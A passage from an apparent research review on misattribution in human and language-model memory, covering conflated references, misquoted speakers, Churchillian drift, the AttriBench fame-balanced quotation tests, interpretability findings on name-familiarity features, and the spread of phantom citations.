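| Subtitle | A Review and New Perspectives | "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives" (2013) |
| Journal | Communications of the ACM | The 2020 paper |
| Year | 2023 | The example in Niimi's prompt |
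| Volume | 66 | Consistent with 2023, since volume 63 appeared in 2020 |

Niimi calls this *memory interference*, in which the model confuses similar records despite having seen each many times. The subtitle matches that of a real, much-cited paper by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, though Niimi describes it only as typical of survey articles. Bengio and Courville also co-wrote the 2014 paper, which makes interference a more plausible explanation than coincidence.

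Niimi overlooked an error in GPT-4.1's author list. The 2014 paper has eight authors, but the list omits Courville, as does the supposedly correct list that Niimi compared it with. Citation tools often shorten a long list to the first six names, an ellipsis and the last name. Dropping the ellipsis gives exactly this list, so GPT-4.1 may have reproduced an omission that people made this way.

Niimi explains interference by comparing the model to a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory. When the network receives part of a stored pattern, it settles on the closest pattern it has stored. If two stored patterns are very similar, it can settle on a blend of both that was never stored. Niimi acknowledges that this is only an analogy. The analogy's link to language models is also loose. Other researchers have shown that attention, the operation by which a model relates the tokens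 in its input to one another, can be written as a kind of Hopfield network. But GPT-4.1 had no papers in its input and was recalling these references from its weights.

One well-documented example doesn't show how common interference is. Niimi checked 68 partly wrong references but doesn't report how many of them mixed details from similar works. Rao and Callison-Burch's distinction between substituted and fabricated details could be used to count them. A better test would compare papers that have nearly the same title as another paper with equally cited papers that don't. If interference is a separate cause, the first group should have more errors, and most of the wrong details should come from the similarly titled paper.

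### The right line and the wrong speaker

Models also quote films and television programmes accurately but credit the wrong character. In *Caption Files and Attribution Reversal in LLMs*, Caulfield looked up a line from the 1953 film *Mogambo*, "he'd bite your finger off just for fun". Clark Gable says it, but Google's AI Overview credited it to Ava Gardner. This makes little sense in the story, because Gable's character owns the animals and Gardner's has just arrived from New York.

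Caulfield suspected that the model had relied on a subtitle file. People upload these files for most well-known films. They give every line with its exact timing but usually don't name the speakers, so the most detailed description of many films online doesn't identify who is talking. Caulfield's own film-checking program retrieved a page from a subtitle site when it searched for "We dine at nine", a line that comes just after the one about the finger. The same program could locate a scene to the minute but put it in a military fort instead of a church.

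The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Caulfield inspected the search results for a neighbouring line in a different program, not the results behind Google's answer. A simple test would be to block the subtitle site and ask again. If the explanation is right, the model was in much the same position as the scientists who had only Kartulis's abstract.

Missing names in search results can't explain every swapped speaker. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg tested several models, with search switched off, on an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Jerry takes a lie-detector test after denying that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*, and George tells him "it's not a lie if you believe it". When shubhamg asked about the scene in a hastily typed message that correctly named Jerry, Claude Opus 4.8 replied that it was George in 19 of 30 attempts. In the conversation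 that prompted the study, it had also given George's line to Jerry and added a girlfriend called Gwen, who is Jerry's girlfriend in a later episode.

This resembles a conjunction error, since the parts are real but the combination is false. It also resembles guessing by plausibility, because George is the habitual liar of the series and characters in the episode joke about it. Opus 4.8 did have the right answer in its weights, since it was wrong only once in 180 attempts when shubhamg asked directly who took the test. The wording of a question can therefore determine whether a model recalls a role correctly, so tests that use only clearly worded questions may miss many errors.

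Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong person in all 36 answers to the direct question, choosing George 20 times and Elaine 16 times, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer all 36 times. The newer Opus 5 wrongly corrected the hasty message in only 2 of 30 attempts, but its wrong answers also reversed George and Jerry.

According to shubhamg, models give a false version when it is more common in the training text or fits the character better. Nobody has counted how often each version of this scene appears in any model's training text, and models answered direct questions about other out-of-character roles almost perfectly. So the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from one scene. Switching off search doesn't rule out subtitles as a cause, because the training text probably contains subtitle files too.

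In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Newer systems have since replaced them, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't measure memory, because the tools were given the text, and in many cases they may have failed to find the right page.

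### Can a model check where a memory came from?

People's and models' errors are most alike when memory isn't involved. The scientists who cited Uplavici had a record with no author's name, and a model that reads a subtitle file has a record with no speakers' names. To correct either error, someone has to find a better record, as Dobell did. Caulfield plans a similar fix for the film-checking program, which would write out who says each line and then search for pages that confirm or contradict those names before describing the scene.

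Errors of memory are harder to compare. People and models can both keep the content and lose its source, but models don't always do this, since some recall author names fairly well. There is still a structural similarity, because pretraining changes the same weights for every document and keeps no record of which document a given fact came from. A model can learn who wrote something if the text names the author, but that name is then one more fact it may recall wrongly.

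People have more cues for identifying a source than language models do. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories of real events typically contain more perceptual detail and fewer traces of thinking than memories of things people thought up themselves. A model that learned a fact from text never heard a voice or saw a page in a library. Plausibility is the only human cue that clearly carries over to models, and it is the cue that would lead a model to substitute George for Jerry.

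Using probes, Chen and colleagues could often tell from a model's hidden states whether an author list was wrong, and other researchers have found a circuit that recognises familiar names. But recognising a name doesn't identify where a fact came from, and the fact that researchers can read a signal doesn't show that the model uses it. A model's account of its own reasoning is also poor evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as the answer. When Opus 5 wrongly put George in the scene, it supported this with an argument about guilty pleasures.

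The comparison with conjunction errors has a firmer basis for models than for people. Reinitz and colleagues had to infer from people's mistakes that the brain stores memories as separable features. A model's storage is known to be distributed, because every fact it has learned is spread across weights that also store other facts. That makes mixtures possible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 combined those particular papers. The only evidence on that question is still the finished reference and its resemblance to the real ones.

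Perfect and Stark's experiment suggests a way to test whether a model shares a specific weakness with people or just has a general tendency to get names wrong. A researcher could give a model a conversation in which several people propose ideas, have it improve some of the ideas and describe others, and later ask who proposed each one. If the model named itself as the source of the improved ideas much more often than the described ones, it would share the human weakness. The researcher would need to run the test both with and without the speakers' names in the model's input, because a model that has the names could look up the answer, which the students couldn't do a week later.

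## Why the famous get credit for what others wrote

People often credit a saying to somebody more famous than the person who came up with it. Language models repeat some of these errors because they learned them from human text, such as the claim that Einstein came up with the line about insanity. They may also favour famous names when they have no such error to copy. There is good evidence that models name the right author less often when that author is obscure, but the evidence is mixed on whether the people they name instead are unusually famous.

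### Churchillian drift and the Matthew effect

Nigel Rees, a British collector of quotations, coined the term *Churchillian drift* for the way credit for a quotation moves from its originator to someone more famous. Langworth's *Churchillian (or Yogi Berra) Drift* reproduces Rees's example of a remark by a lesser-known politician that people end up crediting to Churchill or Napoleon. Langworth, who has edited four books of authenticated Churchill quotations, estimates that at least 80 famous sayings credited to Churchill may not be his, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Illustrious History of Misquoting Winston Churchill*. Shapiro, in *You can quote them*, calls people like Churchill and Disraeli "quotation magnets".

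In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a related pattern in science, which he called the *Matthew effect* after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and when the two write a paper together, readers tend to remember the eminent one. The Matthew effect can occur even if every reference is correct, because it concerns how readers divide credit among people who did the work, whereas Churchillian drift credits somebody who did none of it.

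### How a saying gets a new author

Garson O'Toole is the pen name of Gregory Sullivan, a former computer science researcher at Johns Hopkins University who traces quotations on the website Quote Investigator. His book *Hemingway Didn't Say That* describes ten mechanisms that lead to misquotation and wrong credit, according to Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain*. The table shows six. The cases for the first three come from MEL Magazine, which interviewed O'Toole. The other three fit his definitions but aren't necessarily his examples.

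| Mechanism | How the credit moves | A traced quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Host | People attach a line to a celebrity whose image suits it. | "Well-behaved women seldom make history" (Marilyn Monroe). The historian Laurel Thatcher Ulrich wrote it in 1976, 14 years after Monroe died. |
| Capture | A famous person repeats an existing line and later gets credit for it. | A joke about faking honesty (George Burns). Burns used it in a 1980 memoir, but the actress Celeste Holm had heard it from an unnamed actor by 1962. |
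| Concoction | Somebody makes the line up. | "I cannot tell a lie" (George Washington). Mason Locke Weems added the story to the fifth edition of his biography in 1806. |
| Real-world proximity | The line moves to someone who knew the true author. | A reply to Lady Astor about drinking poisoned coffee (Churchill). The speaker was probably his friend F. E. Smith. |
| Historical fiction | A scriptwriter's line moves to the real person on screen. | "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" (Virginia Woolf). It comes from the film *The Hours*. |
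| Ventriloquy | Somebody sums up a famous person's view, and readers take the summary for a quotation. | "I will defend to the death your right to say it" (Voltaire). Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote it in 1906 to describe his attitude. |

O'Toole also describes confusion between people with similar names and *textual proximity*, in which a famous person gets credit because their name or picture appeared near the words. Textual proximity is the mechanism language models seem most likely to share, since they learn which words tend to occur near each other.

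The categories overlap, and some assignments are guesses. MEL Magazine classifies Churchill as the host of the remark comparing pessimists and optimists. O'Toole traced that wording to a 1919 speech by the mayor of Carlisle, although similar sayings already existed. The choice in the sample fact-check described earlier was between Churchill and a Rev. F. W. Cole of Cardiff, and both may be wrong.

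O'Toole writes, in a passage reproduced by TeleRead (2017), that most of the errors in the book arose through accidents. But accidents don't explain why the famous benefit, because similar names or a nearby picture could just as easily lead someone to credit a famous person's line to an obscure one.

### Does a famous name help a saying spread?

O'Toole explains this by selection. In a passage on Goodreads' *Hemingway Didn't Say That Quotes*, he describes the relationship between a line and the famous person credited with it as symbiotic, because it often makes both more popular. He told MPR News, in *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)* (2017), that people are ready to laugh when they hear that a line is Mark Twain's. If people repeat the Twain version more often, it will eventually replace the others, even if the original mistakes were random.

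Even a small advantage for the famous name could compound. Suppose a line circulates equally often under Twain's name and its true author's, and people repeat the Twain version 10% more in each round of retelling. After 50 rounds, the Twain version is 1.1^50 ≈ 117 times as common as the correct one.

O'Toole's cases can't show whether this happens, because he investigates sayings that have already become popular. If somebody wrongly credited a line to Twain and nobody repeated it, he would probably never hear of it. To test the argument, researchers have to compare the same line with and without a famous name.

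Acerbi and Tehrani (2018), in *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, took 60 fairly unfamiliar quotations about subjects such as love, money and science, and randomly gave some a famous name and others an invented one. In the first experiment, 161 people saw pairs of quotations and chose the more inspirational one. A famous name made no significant difference. The quotations that did better tended to be those that a separate group had chosen more often when no names were attached.

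In another experiment, 190 people each rated the same six quotations. Ratings were higher with a famous name, but the difference was not significant for any of the six. Acerbi and Tehrani also tested labels stating how many earlier participants had chosen a quotation. The labels had some effect, but less than the quotation's content.

These results are evidence that fame doesn't have a large effect on how much people like a line. They are weaker evidence against O'Toole's argument, which is about whether people repeat it. Someone writing a speech may choose the Twain version because the audience has heard of him, without liking it any better. The random pairing also removed the match between a line and a celebrity's image, which O'Toole thinks made Monroe a good host. The experiments were too small to rule out an advantage of a few per cent, which could add up over many retellings.

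Acerbi and Tehrani suggest another explanation. People remember a quotation better than they remember who said it, so they sometimes credit the wrong person when they repeat it. They wrongly credit Einstein more often than Niels Bohr because more people can think of Einstein's name. In this account, a good quotation is already spreading before people credit it to someone famous.

A simple calculation shows that this could work without any selection. Suppose that at each retelling there is a probability a that an obscure name gives way to a famous one, and a probability b of the reverse. In the long run, the share of versions with the famous name is:

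share = a/(a + b)

If a is 5% and b is 0.5%, the famous name ends up on about 91% of versions, even though nobody prefers to repeat the versions that carry it. Dated newspaper archives could help separate the two explanations. If O'Toole is right, a saying should spread faster after it acquires a famous name than similar sayings that never acquire one. If memory errors are the whole explanation, the new name should not affect how fast the saying spreads.

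### Quotations balanced for fame

Berman and colleagues built AttriBench, their quotation test, to find out whether models treat equally famous authors differently by race and gender. They couldn't have tested this with the collection they started from, because its authors were 82% White and 64% male, and the White men had about three times as many Google results as the Black women.

They measured fame by the logarithm of the number of Google results for an author's name. For each Black woman in the collection, a program looked for a White woman, a White man and a Black man with similar numbers of results and usable quotations. It also corrected for earlier mismatches to keep the group averages close. The finished set has 742 authors in each group and 7,964 quotations. Average fame is almost identical across the groups, although matched authors typically differ by a factor of about two. A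 second set contains 7,656 quotations by equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Latino authors.

Google counts are noisy because two people can share a name, so Berman and colleagues checked them by counting the same names in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The two measures agreed well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.77 in the two sets.

The eleven models were GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5, Llama-4 Maverick, Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B. Ten had no reasoning mode or ran with it switched off, and GPT-OSS-120B ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so the scores may understate what the models could do with more reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right author about a quarter of the time when asked directly. Five other models scored below 10% on both sets, and GPT-OSS-120B scored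 below 2%.

Every model was most accurate for White men in the first set. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 percentage points more accurate for them than for any other group, and accuracy was consistently lowest for Black women. In the second set, nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino ones.

The balancing makes it unlikely that fame alone caused these gaps. Berman and colleagues also checked how often 3,188 of the quotations appeared online with their authors' names, and found similar numbers for each group. They leave open the possibility that models guess from a quotation's style or subject. If models mostly guess White men, some guesses will be right by luck, and nearly all of those will be for quotations by White men.

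### Leaving the author out

Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the context in which each quotation was written, without asking for the author. The table shows how often four of the models named nobody, and the average for all eleven.

| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 54.4% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
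| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 78.7% | 76.6% | 81.5% |
| Average of all eleven | 46.8% | 57.1% | 57.9% | 61.3% |

They call this *suppression*, but a model may name nobody because it has not learned who the author is. Since the models recognised White men's quotations more often, we would expect them to mention White men more often.

A second version of the test deals with this by adding the correct author to the model's input, along with four other quotations and their authors. GPT-5.1 then failed to give the right name only about 4% of the time, with hardly any difference between the four groups. This suggests that most of its original gap came from missing information. But GPT-5.1 still failed to name 12.1% of Asian authors in the second set, compared with 4.2% of White ones, and Llama-4 Maverick failed to name 25.6% of Black women and 15.1% of White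 men in the first set. Missing information can't explain these differences, because the correct names were in the input.

### Do the errors go to famous people?

AttriBench shows that obscure authors lose credit more often, since every model was more accurate for more famous authors. When asked directly, GPT-5.1 named the right author for about 27% of the first set and nobody for about 13%, so it must have named a wrong author for about 60%. That is thousands of wrong names, but Berman and colleagues don't analyse whose they were, so AttriBench doesn't show who gains the credit.

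A fairer test would compare the wrong names with those the model gives when it is right, for quotations on similar subjects, rather than just check whether the wrong name was more famous than the right one. Most people whose names a model can produce are more famous than an obscure author, so even a random guess would usually credit someone more famous.

Multiple-choice tests avoid part of this problem because researchers can control the wrong answers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept each question and its correct answer the same and changed how popular the wrong answers were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. These were general factual questions and not specifically about authorship. When all three wrong answers were more popular than the right one, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose a popular option 66% of the time. But in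 that version every wrong answer is a popular one, so the figure mostly reflects how often the model was wrong. Accuracy is more informative:

| Model | Random wrong answers | All more popular than the right one | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
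| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The four small models were no less accurate when the wrong answers were more popular. The two larger models scored about 9 percentage points lower with popular wrong answers than with unpopular ones, which is evidence of a moderate bias towards popular names. The small models may have the same bias. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a very famous wrong answer can be easier to rule out, which would hide the bias.

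When the right answer was "None of the above", models chose it only 11% of the time. They picked the most popular name 34% of the time and the two unpopular names about 27% of the time each. Their preference for the famous name was much weaker than their tendency to pick a name when none was correct.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that every model made fewer errors on questions about scientists when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of a pull towards fame. This was the case in 61.3% of the questions. One version of GPT gave a false answer to 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others. Models probably have enough information about famous scientists to rule them out. The same information could sometimes protect against misattribution, because a model trained on a lot of text about Einstein's papers should be able to rule him out as the author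 of an unrelated one.

### Who gets credit for papers that don't exist

A phantom reference has no true author, so the names in it show whom a model credits when there is no right answer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such references in millions of papers and, for those in arXiv preprints, tried to match the names to real researchers. They couldn't tell for certain which untraceable references came from a model, so they compared the number of these references with the level before language models were widely used and estimated the characteristics of the excess.

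Names in these references were 22.2% less likely than names in real ones to match any researcher's profile. But the researchers whose profiles did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those in real references from the same month and field. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

Both results can be true because the second covers only names that matched. Suppose that 80 of every 100 names in real references match a profile, and that these researchers have published 50 papers on average. In phantom references, about 62 of every 100 names would match, and those researchers would average about 84 papers. The 38 unmatched names don't count towards that average. Models seem to produce the names of prominent researchers or names that belong to nobody in the field, and to leave out many real but obscure researchers.

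The matching method may exaggerate the difference. To avoid confusing people with the same name, Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work. An invented name can still match a real one by chance, and a researcher with hundreds of papers is more likely to have written one on a similar subject. Some of the 68.8% could therefore be chance matches with prolific researchers.

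The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models recommended many of these references too, which would affect far more credit than the phantoms do. But they also found that authors who cite phantoms tend to have published less than others. Newcomers may cite the best-known people in a field whether or not they use a model, so the real references are weaker evidence about models than the names in the phantoms.

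### How a familiar name leads to a wrong paper

Fame can also affect whether a model answers at all. Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, found that it declines to answer questions by default. A group of *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. These features are active for almost any question. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, while familiar names activate other features that suppress them. The model therefore gives a sport for Michael Jordan but declines to give one for Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it.

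This works badly when the model recognizes the person's name but hasn't learned the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

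In the Karpathy case, the features for familiar names were weakly active. The model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, and it made up a paper when they activated the same features for Batson. These experiments are good evidence that familiarity helps decide whether the model answers, though they required unusually strong interventions. Activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't stop the model from answering about Jordan, so other parts of the model must also affect the decision.

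Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar mechanism in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched the models' hidden states for directions that distinguished known names from unknown ones. One direction responded to unknown names of every type, including altered ones such as "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

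To test whether a direction d affected the answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden state h:

h_new = h + αd

With the "unknown" direction added, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction had only a slight effect on how often it declined, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the intervention was strong.

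The directions came from the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, but they also controlled when the chat version declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have used a familiarity signal the model already had. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) supports this in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Making well-known names look less familiar to the model steadily increased how often it declined. Even without intervention, the seven well-known athletes it declined to discuss were mostly among those whose names were least familiar to it.

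Other models may lack an effective version of this mechanism. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

The mechanism explains why a model might credit Karpathy with somebody else's paper but decline to do the same for Batson. When a question names a person, false credit will tend to go to people the model recognises, because it declines to answer about the rest. The mechanism doesn't show that models credit famous authors more often when the question gives only a quotation or title, because there is no author's name to recognise. A familiar-sounding quotation might still suppress the refusal in the same way.

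### Familiar names in human memory

Psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed in 1989 that people can also mistake familiarity for knowledge. *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* describes their first experiment on "false fame". People read aloud a list of names that weren't famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, supposedly so the researchers could time their pronunciation. They then judged which names on a new list were famous, either immediately or a day later.

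A day after reading a list of names, people were more likely to call a name famous if it had been on the list. This didn't happen right after they read the list, when they could still remember where they had seen the name and discount its familiarity. *Attention, memory and consciousness* recounts an older example that Jacoby later used. Someone glances across a street, gets distracted by a shop window, and then crosses the street feeling that they have crossed it before.

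Claude's error about Karpathy is similar because familiarity with a name took the place of more specific knowledge. But Jacoby's participants wrongly inferred that an unknown person was famous, whereas Claude recognised the name of a well-known person and then answered a question it should have declined.

A closer comparison would test whether recent exposure affects models too. Researchers could mention an obscure scientist several times in an unrelated passage, then ask the model for one of the scientist's papers. If the model invented papers more often than without the passage, familiarity from the conversation would have the same effect as familiarity from training. Researchers could also ask people to name papers by well-known and obscure scientists, and count how often people gave a wrong title instead of saying they didn't know.

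### Guessing which model wrote a passage

The clearest evidence that models give credit to famous names comes from asking them which AI model wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each, on subjects ranging from fiction to technical explanation. Every model then read all 1,000 texts and chose the author of each from a list of the ten. The researchers ran the test twice, once with texts of about 100 words and once with texts of about 500.

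The guesses were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and chance would give 10%. Each model wrote the same number of texts, with GPT and Claude models writing 40% of the total and six other models writing the rest. But GPT and Claude models received 97.7% of the guesses for the longer texts and 94.0% for the shorter ones, so credit moved towards the best-known names.

Some of this came from models crediting themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, and Claude Sonnet 4 named itself for too many of the longer texts. But most of the models never named themselves for the longer texts, including several that could correctly identify their own model family. In the written reasoning that Bai and colleagues examined, models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and associated good writing with them. GPT-5 credited one text to Claude because the text contained a "not merely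 X but Y" construction. It was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in the test.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found something similar with older models. When models had to pick out their own answer from several, they tended to choose the one they ranked best, regardless of who had written it. People seem to reason similarly when they hear a witty line and decide it must be Twain's.

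Factors other than prestige could also explain why the models credited GPT and Claude. Those names had probably appeared more often in the models' training text than the names of newer or less widely used competitors, and developers may have trained some of the models on GPT or Claude output. GPT-5 even dismissed "gpt-5" as a name for a model that didn't exist yet. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving models invented names and describing some as leading systems and others as minor ones. If the supposed leaders still received most of the credit, the models' writing styles and the frequency of their names in training text couldn't be the reason.

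## Works that never existed and how citations to them spread

People cited works that don't exist, such as Gerard Salton's imaginary 1975 overview, long before they could ask a language model for references. These phantom references have become much more common since 2023, and models probably account for most of the increase. But when the same phantom reference appears in dozens of papers, it is hard to tell whether the authors copied it from one another, took it from a common source, or each got it from a model.

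### The sample reference in 398 papers

In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) investigated an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly written by J. Van der Geer, J.A.J. Hanraads and R.A. Lupton and published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Kroonenberg, a retired Dutch statistician, came across the reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. He looked for the article because he had once had a colleague called John van de Geer.

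He found only an Italian journal with almost the same name, which didn't start until 2002. The volume number, 163, was also odd because journals in the field usually publish one volume a year. Hanraads seemed to have written nothing else. Elsevier had made up the article to show authors how to format a reference.

Harzing searched the Web of Science on 24 October 2017 and found 398 papers that cited the phantom paper. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those were in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings, for which the conference organisers handle peer review. Harzing then tried to read the 20 most cited of the 398 papers and could open 12. One of them didn't list the phantom, so the database had made a mistake. Of the other 11, six listed it first in their references, three last and two in the middle. Three of the 11 never cited it in the text, and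 eight used it to support unrelated statements.

An entry that so often comes first or last looks like something the authors forgot to delete. Harzing confirmed this when she found a submission template still on a conference website. The template was a complete article for authors to type over, with the Van der Geer reference as a sample entry at the end. Two of the papers had also kept the template's sample references to a book and a book chapter, which authors would have had no reason to include if they had copied a single reference from another paper.

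Most of these authors therefore didn't copy the reference from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury's method for analyzing misprints would have counted one original error and 397 copiers, which is correct only if leaving a template unfinished counts as copying.

The explanation works less well for about forty papers in established journals, which cite the phantom paper for claims about subjects such as semiconductors and blood pressure. Harzing suspects a bug in the typesetting software, combined with numbered references, which make errors hard to notice. A leftover entry at the top of a numbered list could have the same effect without a bug, because every "[1]" in the text would point to it. The other references in those papers should then also be off by one.

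Elsevier later changed the year in its sample reference from 2000 to 2010. Authors who left in the sample reference from the new template would therefore cite the 2010 version, while those who copied the citation from older papers would still cite the 2000 version. Harzing found only about a dozen citations that had the new year or lacked an author, but the change was still recent at the time.

### An article Ben Williamson never wrote

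In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who studies data and education at the University of Edinburgh, saw a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. It cited a nonexistent article under his name. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026), he reports that a quick search turned up a second version of the same citation.

| | In the manuscript | Found online |
|---|---|---|
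| Title | Education governance and datafication | Education Governance and Datafication |
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | European Educational Research Journal | Education and Information Technologies |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Both versions are plausible. Williamson has published in the first journal, has written with Nelli Piattoeva, and works on all the topics in the title.

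Tay found that the phantom had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so Tay thought people had probably created the phantom by misremembering or conflating real papers. Williamson and Piattoeva did publish on related topics in 2019 and 2020. But Tay warned that the citing papers came from very poor sources and that their dates might be wrong.

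Another reason to doubt the dates is that the two versions in the table are dated 2021 and 2022, and a paper that really came out in 2019 could only have cited a version with an earlier year. Crossref, which registers DOIs for most journal articles, records when a publisher registered each one, so researchers could check the date of any citing paper that has a DOI. Until somebody does, the early citations are weak evidence that a person invented the article.

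Citations to the nonexistent work kept spreading, and by March 2026 Williamson was telling *The Observer* that it had a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026). Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a later analysis, whose author argues that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. He examined 137 papers and found duplicated references in nearly 30% of cases. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Tay's figure of 43, which is the count on a single Google Scholar record.

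He also had AI write ten essays about datafication and school governance, in which 9.2% of the references were phantoms. One exactly matched the most common version of the Williamson phantom, so a model can give the reference to somebody who has never seen it in a paper. The match doesn't show whether the model had learned the phantom in training, found it online or reassembled it from the same parts.

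### How a missing article gets a record

Google Scholar counts citations by extracting the references from each paper it indexes and matching them to other papers in its index. If it can't match a reference, it may create a new record from that reference alone and label it "[CITATION]". Such a record has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it has a title, authors and a citation count. Tay suspects that several papers must cite a work before Google Scholar creates a record like this for it.

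These records have a legitimate purpose, because many real works exist only in print or on websites that Google Scholar doesn't index. Tay's own blog posts have them. But a record for a work that never existed looks the same as a record for an old book, and each new citation makes it look more genuine. Some library systems even turn a reference into a catalogue page with a button for requesting the item.

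OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two open databases that many AI research tools search, don't seem to create records for unmatched references. The Web of Science lets users search for these references, which is how Harzing found the 398 papers, but few people know about the feature.

Databases can also make the opposite error and match a phantom to a real paper that resembles it. Naddaf and Quill describe what looks like such a case in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work, but he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Such a link gives the phantom a real paper's record and the real author a citation they may not deserve.

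Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so chatbots can rarely access its records. But they can still find papers that cite a nonexistent work. One such paper, Williamson's article, misled the free version of ChatGPT in Tay's test, described earlier. A person who sees 43 citations and a chatbot that finds a citing page make much the same mistake, since both treat a reference to a work as evidence that the work exists.

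### Counting phantom references

In the largest count, Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and re-extracted some titles that software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers looked up in Google Scholar.

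Their estimate is the increase in unmatched references since November 2022. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 1.91% in SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The researchers projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 phantom references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample of papers, so the estimate depends heavily on that sample.

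An excess of unmatched references could have other causes, such as databases not yet having indexed very recent papers. To check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the share of nonexistent references was broadly in line with the estimates.

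Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for phantom references and published the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. They found 4,406 in 2,810 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The share of papers with at least one phantom reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

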